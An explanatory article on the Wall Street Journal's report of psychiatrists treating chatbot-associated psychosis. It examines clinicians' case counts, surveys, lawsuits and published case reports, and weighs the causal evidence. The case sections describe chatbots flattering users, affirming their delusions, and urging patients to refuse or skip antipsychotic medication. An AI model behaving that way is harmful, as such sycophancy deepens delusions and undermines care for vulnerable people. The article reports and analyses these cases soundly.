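# The Wall Street Journal report on psychiatrists treating chatbot-linked psychosis

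## What the Journal reported

AI-associated psychosis is a name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy use of an AI chatbot. It is not a recognized diagnosis, and using the term does not settle whether the chatbot plays any part in the illness. Press accounts of such cases multiplied from the spring of 2025. In *AI chatbots linked to psychosis, say doctors*, *The Wall Street Journal* reporters Schechner and Jargon (2025) wrote that leading psychiatrists in the United States and Europe increasingly agreed that using chatbots might be linked to cases of psychosis. Dow Jones Newswires, the news agency of the *Journal*'s publisher, sent the article out on December 27, 2025, and the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted it two days later.

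The article is based on interviews, not a study, and has no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who stayed well. It reports what a number of specialists had come to think by December 2025, but interviews cannot establish how often chatbot use ends in psychosis or whether it causes psychosis.

Both reporters had covered the subject for months. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the newspaper's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes that work. In July 2025 Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism who came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a major scientific breakthrough, and who then went into hospital with psychosis. In early August Sam Schechner and the data reporter Sam Kessler collected publicly available ChatGPT conversations and found a recurring pattern in which the chatbot reinforced users' delusions about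 religious awakenings, otherworldly origins or scientific discoveries. A tip then led Jargon to Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after posting long chat logs online. Cases found through tips and public logs tend to be dramatic. The December article turned to doctors, who see a different group, people ill enough to need care.

### The terms

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Many things can cause it, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, stimulant drugs and prolonged lack of sleep. It has three signs. Hallucinations are perceptions with no source outside the mind, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Disorganized thinking shows in speech that jumps between topics until a listener cannot follow. Delusions are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not share. The cultural condition excludes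 ordinary religious belief. In a grandiose delusion, the person believes they have an exceptional power or mission, or have made an exceptional discovery.

The reporters listed the three signs to define psychosis, not to report that the patients had all three. Delusions are the main symptom in the cases they describe, and most are grandiose. The article offers little support for the idea that the patients heard voices. Some psychiatrists object to the phrase "AI psychosis" because it applies the name of a broad condition to cases that mostly involve delusions.

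A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The *Journal* mentions OpenAI's ChatGPT most often. ChatGPT bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a false belief the user has typed becomes part of the input for the next answer. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If a user claims to have made a discovery in physics, a sycophantic chatbot is likely to praise the idea and elaborate on it, whereas a friend might ask when the user last slept.

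### What the psychiatrists told the reporters

Schechner and Jargon wrote that over the previous nine months, these experts had seen, or reviewed the files of, dozens of patients whose symptoms followed prolonged, delusion-filled conversations with AI tools. "Dozens" is imprecise because it includes both psychiatrists' own patients and files from elsewhere, two experts may have read the same file, and the reporters gave no total. They also reported dozens of potential cases that had emerged since the spring, and the two groups could well overlap.

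Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), said he had treated 12 patients in hospital and three more in an outpatient clinic for chatbot-linked psychosis. He said the technology might not introduce the delusion, but the person tells the computer that something is real, and the computer accepts it and reflects it back, which makes it "complicit in cycling that delusion." His claim is about what sustains a false belief once someone holds it, which is narrower than claiming that chatbots make healthy people ill.

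The reporters called the illness of Sakata's patients "AI-induced psychosis", which implies that AI caused it. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a January 2026 article, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma explains that he and his colleagues at the same university say "AI-associated" instead, because they do not know how the psychosis and the chatbot use are related. Sarma calls it a chicken-and-egg problem. A person may become ill after long conversations with a chatbot, or may start having them because the illness has begun.

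The article quotes three more psychiatrists. Adrian Preda, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, said that chatbots "simulate human relationships" and that nothing in history had done so before. Preda compared the condition to monomania, an old term for fixation on a single idea. Joe Pierre, who works at UCSF like Sakata, said that doctors have to look more carefully at such a case and ask why this person, by coincidence, became psychotic while using a chatbot. The third, Hamilton Morrin, works at King's College London. Three of the four named doctors work in the University of California system, two of them at UCSF. Others may have spoken to the reporters without being named, but as far as a reader can check, the agreement among "top psychiatrists" rests on a small and fairly close group. The reporters also drew on published work, including a case report about a woman who believed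 she was speaking with her dead brother and a Danish search of hospital records.

The doctors were wary of saying that chatbots cause psychosis, but they expected further research to show that long conversations with a chatbot can be a risk factor for it. A risk factor, such as heavy cannabis use, raises the odds of the illness without being enough to produce it alone. The doctors' forecast is only informed clinical opinion.

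An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company continues to improve ChatGPT's training so that it recognizes signs of distress, de-escalates conversations and guides people toward "real-world support". She added that OpenAI works closely with mental-health clinicians on ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments. In that statement the company neither accepted nor disputed a link with psychosis. According to excerpts in *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, a post on the technology news discussion site Slashdot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that he could see ways in which seeking companionship from a chatbot could go wrong, but that the company planned to give adults leeway to decide for themselves. In the same excerpts, the reporters noted that most people who use chatbots do not develop mental-health problems and that it is hard to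 quantify how many do become psychotic.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

The reporters wrote that several people had died by suicide, at least one person had been murdered, and wrongful-death suits had followed. The known killing is that of Suzanne Adams, 83, in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025; police said that her son, Soelberg, beat and strangled her and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother, Fortune (2025) reported. A month earlier, two legal groups had filed seven suits, four over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), those plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. On February 3, 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy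 grouped the Adams estate's suit with others against OpenAI, including Irwin's (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Soelberg's estate has a separate federal suit over his suicide, and in April a judge refused to halt it while the state cases proceed, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. Hagens Berman, the law firm that filed it, lists the case as active and OpenAI's motion to dismiss as denied at least in part. By December 1, 2026, the grouped state suits in San Francisco numbered 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute in those suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law, while the families argue that its design choices are product defects. Character.AI,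 a maker of role-play chatbots that the *Journal* article also mentions, settled a suit over a teenager's suicide in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

A complaint gives one side's account, and a judge who declines to dismiss it has decided only that the claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The suits also can't be used to count psychosis cases, because not all of them allege psychosis. The family of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, alleges that ChatGPT caused addiction and depression and eventually advised him on how to end his life. The Adams case bears more directly on the psychiatrists' concern, because the estate's argument depends on the chatbot's effect on a delusion.

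### How others retold the article

The wording of the main claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Schechner and Jargon wrote in their opening sentence that chatbot use "might be linked" to psychosis. The headline on the Mint reprint omits "might". An editor at Slashdot restored the qualification with "may be linked". Futurism, a technology news site, made the claim stronger. Landymore's article there, *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis*, presented the *Journal*'s findings under the line "A consensus is emerging." None of the psychiatrists Landymore quotes calls the link almost certain.

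One could defend the headline if "linked" means only that some people became psychotic during heavy chatbot use, which the patient files show. But "linked to developing psychosis" suggests that the chatbot use led to the psychosis, and smaller changes in the text give the same impression. The *Journal* wrote that Sakata treated hospitalized patients "with" AI-induced psychosis, while Landymore wrote that they were in hospital "because of" it. OpenAI had estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Futurism called these signs of "AI psychosis", as though the company had traced the symptoms to its own product. Landymore does acknowledge at the start of the article that the fault of the AI tools is still under debate, and later reports that psychiatrists are wary of calling chatbots an outright cause, but the headline includes neither caveat.

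The *Journal* used stronger language in its Online Journalism Awards entry, writing that Irwin "was led by ChatGPT" to his belief and that similarities among the logs show a potential risk in the chatbot's "basic programming". The logs Schechner and Kessler collected can show that the pattern recurs, but not how common it is among all conversations, because users who make their chats public are not a random sample. It is also seldom possible to tell from a log alone what state the user was in beforehand.

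Readers on Slashdot raised objections within hours. One asked how many of these people would have become psychotic without AI, and suggested that OpenAI's weekly figure might be no higher than the ordinary rate of psychosis. The comparison is rough, since a weekly share of users and a rate of new illness measure different things. But it is a fair reply to Pierre's question about coincidence, because some of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users will fall ill while using it whatever the chatbot does. Another reader asked whether people take to chatbots because they are already unwell, which is Sarma's chicken-and-egg problem. A third compared the story to earlier scares over Dungeons & Dragons and heavy metal. That parallel is weaker because a chatbot, unlike a record, responds to what the user has just written.

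On January 26, 2026, *The New York Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists with patients who use chatbots, whereas the *Journal* had named four doctors. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) describes those experiences as overwhelmingly negative, though some clinicians also reported benefits.

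## What psychiatrists say they have seen

The *Journal*'s figure of 12 hospital patients was more than four months old when the article appeared. Keith Sakata first gave it on August 11, 2025, in a thread on the social network X, where he wrote that he had seen a dozen people go into hospital after "losing touch with reality because of AI," according to Harrison Dupré, in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*. He repeated the count that month to several newspapers and websites, referring to the same dozen patients each time.

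Sakata was then in the fourth year of his residency, according to Awesome Capital's *AI Psychosis* (2025), a repost of a Medscape article. TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025) summarizes an interview in which he stressed that the 12 were his own patients, not a total for the hospital. They made up a fairly small fraction of the people he treats, according to *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, an article in the policy newsletter Slow Boring. All had severe psychotic symptoms and had gone through medical screening.

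Most of the patients were men between 18 and 45, according to a digest of Business Insider's *I'm a psychiatrist who's had patients with 'AI psychosis.'* *San Francisco psychiatrist warns of rise in AI psychosis cases*, a retelling of the same account, adds that many worked in engineering or similar fields. The patients had exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot. One patient's conversation about quantum mechanics started normally and turned into something Sakata called almost religious.

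Most of the patients told Sakata about the chatbot themselves. They showed him transcripts on their phones, and one brought a printout, he said in The Washington Post's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* In the other cases, relatives mentioned that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. The transcripts are better evidence than the relatives' accounts because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. Relatives are recalling what happened after a frightening event, and are probably looking for an explanation.

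Many of the patients had other risk factors for psychosis. In interviews, Sakata mentioned mental illness, alcohol, stimulant drugs, a recent job loss, poor sleep, isolation, pregnancy and infection. Several of these could explain the illness without the chatbot. Patients whose only risk factor was heavy chatbot use would be the most informative cases, but Sakata did not say in any of these interviews which patients had which factors, so it is unclear whether any of the 12 fit that description.

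Sakata's observation about speed is more suggestive. In several patients, symptoms seemed to intensify over a few days of continuous chatbot use, whereas a first psychosis usually builds slowly. The Medscape article cites a Yale study that found an average of about 22 months between the earliest changes and a full episode. Those 22 months include a long period of faint symptoms that a family can easily miss, while Sakata was describing the last stretch before admission, so the two periods are not quite comparable. Psychosis from mania or stimulants can also come on within days, and his patients included people with mood disorders and people who used stimulants.

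### What Sakata meant by "because of AI"

The phrase in the August thread is stronger than most of what Sakata has said. In the same thread, he cautioned that linking AI to a break with reality is different from saying AI caused it, and he called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun." Later that month, he told Slow Boring that "A.I. isn't causing psychosis" and that it accelerates and intensifies the illness in people who are already vulnerable.

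These statements are not fully consistent, because a trigger is a kind of cause. If an episode would not have happened that month without the chatbot, the chatbot helped to cause it. Sakata also compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker, and doctors readily say that smoking causes lung cancer. He probably means that a chatbot cannot make a healthy person psychotic by itself but can bring on or worsen an episode in someone already at risk.

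Sakata's 12 patients are consistent with that view, but also with the view that the episodes would have run the same course without a chatbot. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, from fall 2026, Karthik Sarma illustrates his chicken-and-egg problem with a patient who showers a lot during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. To choose between the two views, Sakata would need to compare his patients with similar people who were equally short of sleep and used the same drugs but had not been talking to a chatbot.

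Sakata also works with technology companies. He red-teams language models, trying to provoke harmful answers so that developers can fix them, and advises on safety benchmarks. He has also advised Sunflower Sober, an addiction-recovery startup. This work gives him a better idea than most psychiatrists of how a chatbot behaves thousands of messages into a conversation. It also gives him a professional interest in the problem being important, but that is no reason to doubt that he treated 12 such people.

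Outsiders cannot examine Sakata's cases. As of December 2026, he does not appear to have published them in a medical journal or given a newer count. Reports also differ on when he admitted the 12 patients. The Washington Post says "so far this year," TBPN Digest says over the past year, and Medscape says over a few months. When Schechner and Jargon reported in December 2025, the number of hospital patients was still 12, and the only addition was three outpatients. Sakata may have seen no new cases in hospital since August, or he may have been repeating the old figure. His colleague Joe Pierre has seen "a handful of cases," according to UCSF, but without published details no one can tell whether any of those patients are also among Sakata's.

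### The *New York Times* survey

The *Times* reporters Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill gathered a much larger set of accounts for *How Bad Are A.I. Delusions? We Asked People Treating Them*. More than 100 clinicians responded, and over 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. That figure combines the two problems, so the number who had seen psychosis is smaller by an unknown amount.

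A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville reported seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Some had no history of mental illness. One clinician described the chatbot as a patient's "meth." In another case, a health professional on medication for attention deficit disorder came to believe that her dead brother was communicating with her through a chatbot. She is very probably the woman in the UCSF case report that the *Journal* had cited a month earlier, so the two newspapers' collections probably overlap.

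Only one psychiatrist, a forensic specialist at the University of California, Davis, gave both the number of cases she had seen and the number of people she had evaluated. She said she had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in the previous year, and that chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crime. Both had developed messianic beliefs, and in one case the chatbot had expanded on the psychotic ideas. Two in 30 is about 7 percent, but with so few cases the true share among such defendants could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22 percent. Defendants whom a court or lawyer sends to a psychiatrist are also far more likely to be psychotic than other people, so the figure is not an estimate for chatbot users in general.

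The summary in Becker's Behavioral Health does not explain how the *Times* found its respondents or report how many clinicians the journalists approached. If they wrote to 200 people and 100 replied with stories, the problem is common in clinics. If they put out an open call that reached tens of thousands, the same 100 replies would be compatible with most clinicians having seen nothing. The survey establishes that many professionals in different places have independently come to suspect chatbots of harming patients, but it cannot provide a rate.

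### John Torous's experience

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and specializes in treating psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about "AI psychosis." It never came, he said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* in April 2026. He said the cases he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics look very different from those in press reports, which he thinks may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia. He also objects that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, which obscures the patients for whom it might be accurate.

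Torous told a US House subcommittee in 2025 that chatbot companies lack strong incentives for safety, and he regards very long conversations and the belief that a chatbot is sentient as real risks. He accepts that a chatbot can worsen existing delusions or become their subject, but considers it "very rare" for one to set off psychosis in someone with no history of it. Sakata's view is similar on that point, as he says his patients came in with vulnerabilities. The two disagree mostly about how often chatbots are involved in these milder ways and how much attention such cases deserve.

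Patients in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to blame AI for it. They think the delusion is reality, as the psychosis researcher James MacCabe pointed out to TIME. This weakens part of Torous's argument, his report of a general consensus in his field that people are not coming to hospital and saying "AI caused this." Sakata's patients did not come in blaming ChatGPT either. They showed him the transcripts, or their families brought the subject up, so a doctor who waits for patients to blame AI will miss cases like these. Torous's report that no wave arrived is stronger evidence, because he knows the illness well and was expecting to see more of it.

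### Surveys of clinicians

Asking a random sample of psychiatrists how many such patients they had treated in the past year could provide better evidence than conflicting anecdotes. Three professional bodies surveyed their fields in the first months of 2026, but none published that figure.

The Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members in January and February and received 97 responses, reported in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. The survey asked whether members had treated any cases in which interactions with AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. Of the 93 who answered that question, 31 said yes. The question was broad enough to include a patient whose health worries grew after talking to a chatbot and, read literally, one who felt better. The published summary also describes the same 31 people as having encountered,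 directly or through a close colleague, someone who uses AI for mental-health purposes. That is a much weaker claim, and it is unclear which question the members thought they were answering.

Their opinions were clearer. About 62 percent chose the view that the idea of AI psychosis is misleading but the phenomenon is concerning, 20 percent called it simply concerning, and fewer than 9 percent thought it overblown. The respondents belong to a society for digital psychiatry, so they think about the subject more than most of their colleagues do. The society also works with Torous's team on the model-testing site MindBench.ai, and its members' majority view is close to his.

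A far larger survey, the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), drew responses from more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada between January 10 and February 1. The published highlights cover note-taking, training, regulation and the conditions for which AI might be useful. They include no figure for patients who became psychotic while using a chatbot, though 78 percent of respondents supported age restrictions on chatbots.

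The third survey covered psychologists, who cannot prescribe drugs in most of the United States and are less likely than psychiatrists to admit a psychotic patient to hospital. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 of them in April 2026. Three in four said that patients had talked about using AI, and 97 percent believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviors, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). The 97 percent figure measures worry rather than cases. The association drew a random sample, but fewer than 6 percent of the psychologists it invited took part. Mega Doctor News' *Patients Increasingly Use Chatbots as Therapists, Psychologists Report* puts the number of invitations at more than 22,000. Psychologists with strong feelings about chatbots may well have been the most likely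 to reply.

### Why honest clinicians can disagree

Sakata and Torous could both be describing their own patients accurately, and records from Vanderbilt give a rough idea of how. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions and decided to search the medical center's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, among 215,712 who had received mental health care over more than three years. At that rate, about one patient in 7,700, a psychiatrist with an ordinary caseload could work for years without seeing a case.

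The cases were not spread evenly. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, so a ward that admits people in a first crisis will see many more such cases than a clinic that follows patients with long-standing schizophrenia. Twenty-four of the 28 cases dated from after May 2024, or roughly a dozen a year for the whole medical center. The Vanderbilt psychologist in the *Times* survey had seen seven in a single year. This is probably partly because such patients tend to end up with a few specialists and partly because clinicians leave many cases out of their notes. Sakata's patients also came from San Francisco, which has many young engineers who use chatbots all day, but so does Boston, so geography alone can't explain why his experience differs from Torous's.

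What psychiatrists see also depends on what they ask. Sakata and some others now ask about AI at intake, and will discover chatbot use that colleagues who don't ask would miss. Even a direct question may not be enough, because some patients mention the chatbot but withhold what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review. A psychiatrist would need those details to judge the chatbot's influence. But if psychiatrists ask everyone, they will find many patients with psychosis who have used ChatGPT only for recipes or homework, and a doctor looking for a connection may see one where there is none.

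Even experienced raters can disagree about what counts as a case. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, had pairs of clinically experienced raters read the same 185 accounts of harm, which users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group called the Human Line Project. The two raters agreed on whether the person had delusions 71 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52, which is only moderate. For whether this was the first appearance of a new mental illness, kappa was 0.35. Torous's "very rare" depends on a question close to that one. A psychiatrist who sees the patient in person should do better than someone reading a short online form, but much of the public evidence also consists of brief accounts written afterward.

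The same reports show how easily an old illness can be mistaken for a new one. More than half of the 95 people who wrote about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only eight of the 90 accounts from relatives, partners and friends did. The form for this second group had no question about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains much of the gap. A reporter interviewing a grieving family, or a doctor with only an hour to talk to the patient's roommate, may also miss an earlier diagnosis. Torous makes this complaint about press accounts, and it applies to some clinical accounts too.

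Finally, journalists are more likely to hear from psychiatrists who have seen cases. A psychiatrist who has treated several such patients may post about it, as Sakata did, and reporters will then call. One who has seen none usually has no reason to say so. Torous was heard because he was already prominent in digital psychiatry. There may be many other doctors like him who have seen no cases and whom no newspaper has quoted.

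## Published case reports

Four of Sakata's colleagues at UCSF have published one of their cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A," who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. It is the case report (a doctor's account of a single patient in a medical journal) that Schechner and Jargon cited. It is more useful than most of what psychiatrists have told reporters because its authors read the patient's chat logs and quote from them.

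### The woman who looked for her brother

Ms. A worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. The case report lists only anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder among her relatives. She had worked with language models and understood them well, though she had never used a chatbot.

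She started using GPT-4o after being on call, with a 36-hour sleep deficit. Most of her questions were mundane, but some were about her brother, a software engineer who had been dead for three years. She asked whether he had made a digital copy of himself before his death and meant her to discover it. Through another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more and more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy."

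ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed many traces he had left online and wrote that emerging "digital resurrection" tools could let her create an imitation of him that felt real to talk to. This is roughly true, since companies sell chatbots that imitate the dead. The replies grew more affirming as the night went on, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. The chatbot wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

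Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night when she needed it. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis," though her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

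Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both of her earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, asked it for therapy and talked with it at length about their relationship. An automatic upgrade had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate." The belief about her brother came back three months after the first episode, when she had lost sleep because of air travel. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to the hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days without persistent delusions.

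### Why the relapse does not isolate the chatbot

Ms. A used a chatbot and became psychotic, recovered in the hospital, then used a chatbot and became psychotic again. The relapse doesn't establish that the chatbot caused her psychosis, because at least four other things changed at the same time. Doctors use a similar sequence to test whether a drug is causing a rash. They stop the drug, and if the rash clears and then returns when the patient resumes the drug, they have good evidence that the drug is the cause, provided nothing else changed.

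| | Before the first episode | In the hospital | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another night awake | Sedative at night as needed | Cut short by air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three in turn, ending with cariprazine | Stopped |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, through the night | Not reported | GPT-5, long conversations |

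The stimulant or the lost sleep could also explain the pattern of illness, recovery and relapse. Factors like these are confounders, because they came and went with the chatbot use and could explain the illness without it. All of them are plausible here. An antidepressant can also set off mania in a person with bipolar disorder, and stopping an antipsychotic soon after a first episode often leads to another. The chatbot is hardly needed to explain the second episode.

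Pierre and colleagues add that the delusions in the second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that she could become deluded only if a chatbot agreed with her. But it does not rule out that GPT-4o contributed to the first episode, because she already had the belief before the relapse, and an old delusion may return more easily than a new one forms.

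Sleep is harder to classify than the drugs. Ms. A had already lost sleep from being on call before she opened ChatGPT, and that loss is a rival explanation independent of the chatbot. She then spent the following night awake with the chatbot. If the conversation kept her up, lost sleep was one way the chatbot harmed her, and counting it only as a rival explanation would hide that effect. If she was awake because a manic episode was starting, the sleeplessness and the long conversation were both symptoms. The chat logs are compatible with either possibility.

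The timing is better evidence that the chatbot contributed. Joe Pierre told Live Science that the idea arose only during the night of immersive use and that "there was no precursor," so Ms. A probably did not have a fully formed delusion when she turned to ChatGPT. She may still have been becoming ill, since an illness can start before the first delusion appears, and she was the one who wrote that she was supposed to find something. Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia University psychiatrist who was not involved in the case, said that in a single patient it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

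In the article from UCSF (2026), Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the case report, adds a middle possibility to his chicken-and-egg problem, which is that a chatbot could make people who are already susceptible fall ill sooner or more severely. Ms. A's history fits this best, though her heavy chatbot use could also have been an early symptom. The case report does not include whether she had been through similar nights before, as people who work on call often go short of sleep. If she had done so many times on the same dose of methylphenidate and stayed well, the chatbot would be the new element, and the evidence that it contributed to her illness would be much stronger.

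### OpenAI's objection and the authors' own doubts

OpenAI pointed out to Schechner and Jargon that the woman had described herself as prone to "magical thinking," took an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had gone for long stretches without sleep before both hospital stays. These details are accurate and come from the case report. They are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT alone made her ill, which Pierre and colleagues do not make, but weaker evidence against the suggestion that it contributed. Another risk factor might matter in someone who already has several, and her longstanding magical thinking had not made her psychotic before.

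The *Journal*'s short account leaves out that her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic before her second hospital stay, and that ChatGPT gave her little encouragement that time. Without those details, the two stays look like stronger evidence than they are.

The authors argue both for and against the chatbot having caused the delusions. If chatbots merely encourage beliefs that people already hold or half hold, the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal," and the patient's second admission supports that reading. Delusions have also long borrowed from the technology of their time, so the recent press coverage could be a moral panic. But the logs show that ChatGPT replied to her, unlike the televisions that people with psychosis have believed were sending them messages. The authors conclude that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions.

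"Clearly" is too strong, because we know what the chatbot wrote but can only infer, however reasonably, how it affected Ms. A. The paper also proposes that treating a chatbot as a godlike intelligence may be a warning sign, and that teaching people how AI works might help prevent such episodes. Both ideas may be right, but Ms. A's case is weak support for the second, because she became ill despite knowing how language models work.

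### Chatbots that argued against medication

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London case in which drugs were an obvious possible cause besides the chatbot. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend after about a week of abnormal behavior. The behavior began at a recreational event where he took psilocybin (about 10 grams of dried mushrooms, plus a liquid preparation), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that someone should study the link between it and AI. He had no hallucinations.

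He gave the authors the transcript of a conversation with GPT-4o that started after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of the conversation encouraged his thinking. "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," the chatbot wrote, and it offered ideas for promoting and branding his revelations. When he asked what mania was, probably from the hospital, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. This is bad reasoning, since a manic person can ask about mania, and it came when he most needed to take his doctors seriously.

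The doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine. The chatbot discouraged him from taking it, and he declined it, telling staff that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. This is the most direct link between a chatbot's reply and a patient's action in any of these cases, because the advice is in the transcript and the patient gave it as a reason. But he may have been inclined to refuse the drug anyway. He accepted it after doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, then refused it again weeks later in a private hospital, when his care plan had already restricted his chatbot use.

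His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT." Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He spent six weeks in the private hospital, where he was mildly manic at first, but his remaining symptoms cleared without olanzapine. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They found no request for flattery in the transcript, though he could have made one in a chat they did not see. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis." He also put the same prompt into a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor. This single informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that the replies he got were not inevitable.

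*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case in which a chatbot interfered with treatment. The patient, a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety, believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve them. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed paliperidone, an antipsychotic, as a daily pill. Six weeks later he was only slightly better and had become secretive. A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. When he expressed worry about the drug, the chatbot agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

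According to the case report, the patient's heavy chatbot use began after he was already ill and kept him from getting better. Because of that timing, it is unlikely to have caused his psychosis. The team switched him to long-acting injections of the same drug and explained to him how chatbots work. They also agreed on a plan with him that limited his chatbot use to brief, supervised tasks and moved him toward an in-person support group. Over about three months, he held his delusions less firmly and began to say that the chatbot had misled him.

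The injections alone might explain the improvement, because they deliver the drug even on days when the patient would refuse a pill. The authors note that his stability closely tracked his acceptance of the injections, and acknowledge that he may have skipped pills simply because he did not think he was ill. They do not report reading the conversations. His safety plan included deleting his chat history, which was probably good for him but removed the best evidence of what the chatbot had told him.

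### Fever, drugs and a marriage

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient, a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, bizarre behavior and confusion that came and went. She had a fast pulse and a low fever. She also had grandiose delusions, believed her thoughts were being broadcast to others, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Doctors had to consider physical illness first, because fever with fluctuating confusion can be a sign of delirium or brain inflammation, and either can cause psychosis without chatbot use. The hospital admitted her to pediatric care, where doctors found no underlying physical disease after extensive investigations. Aquilina still thinks the girl probably had a virus at the time. The girl had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

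Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its answers suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it. Her manic symptoms cleared during three weeks of intensive treatment at home with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after the emergency visit, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Given that diagnosis, her family history of mood disorder and her earlier depressive symptoms, she might eventually have become manic without a chatbot. The chatbot could still have made the episode happen sooner, and it very probably supplied some of what she believed.

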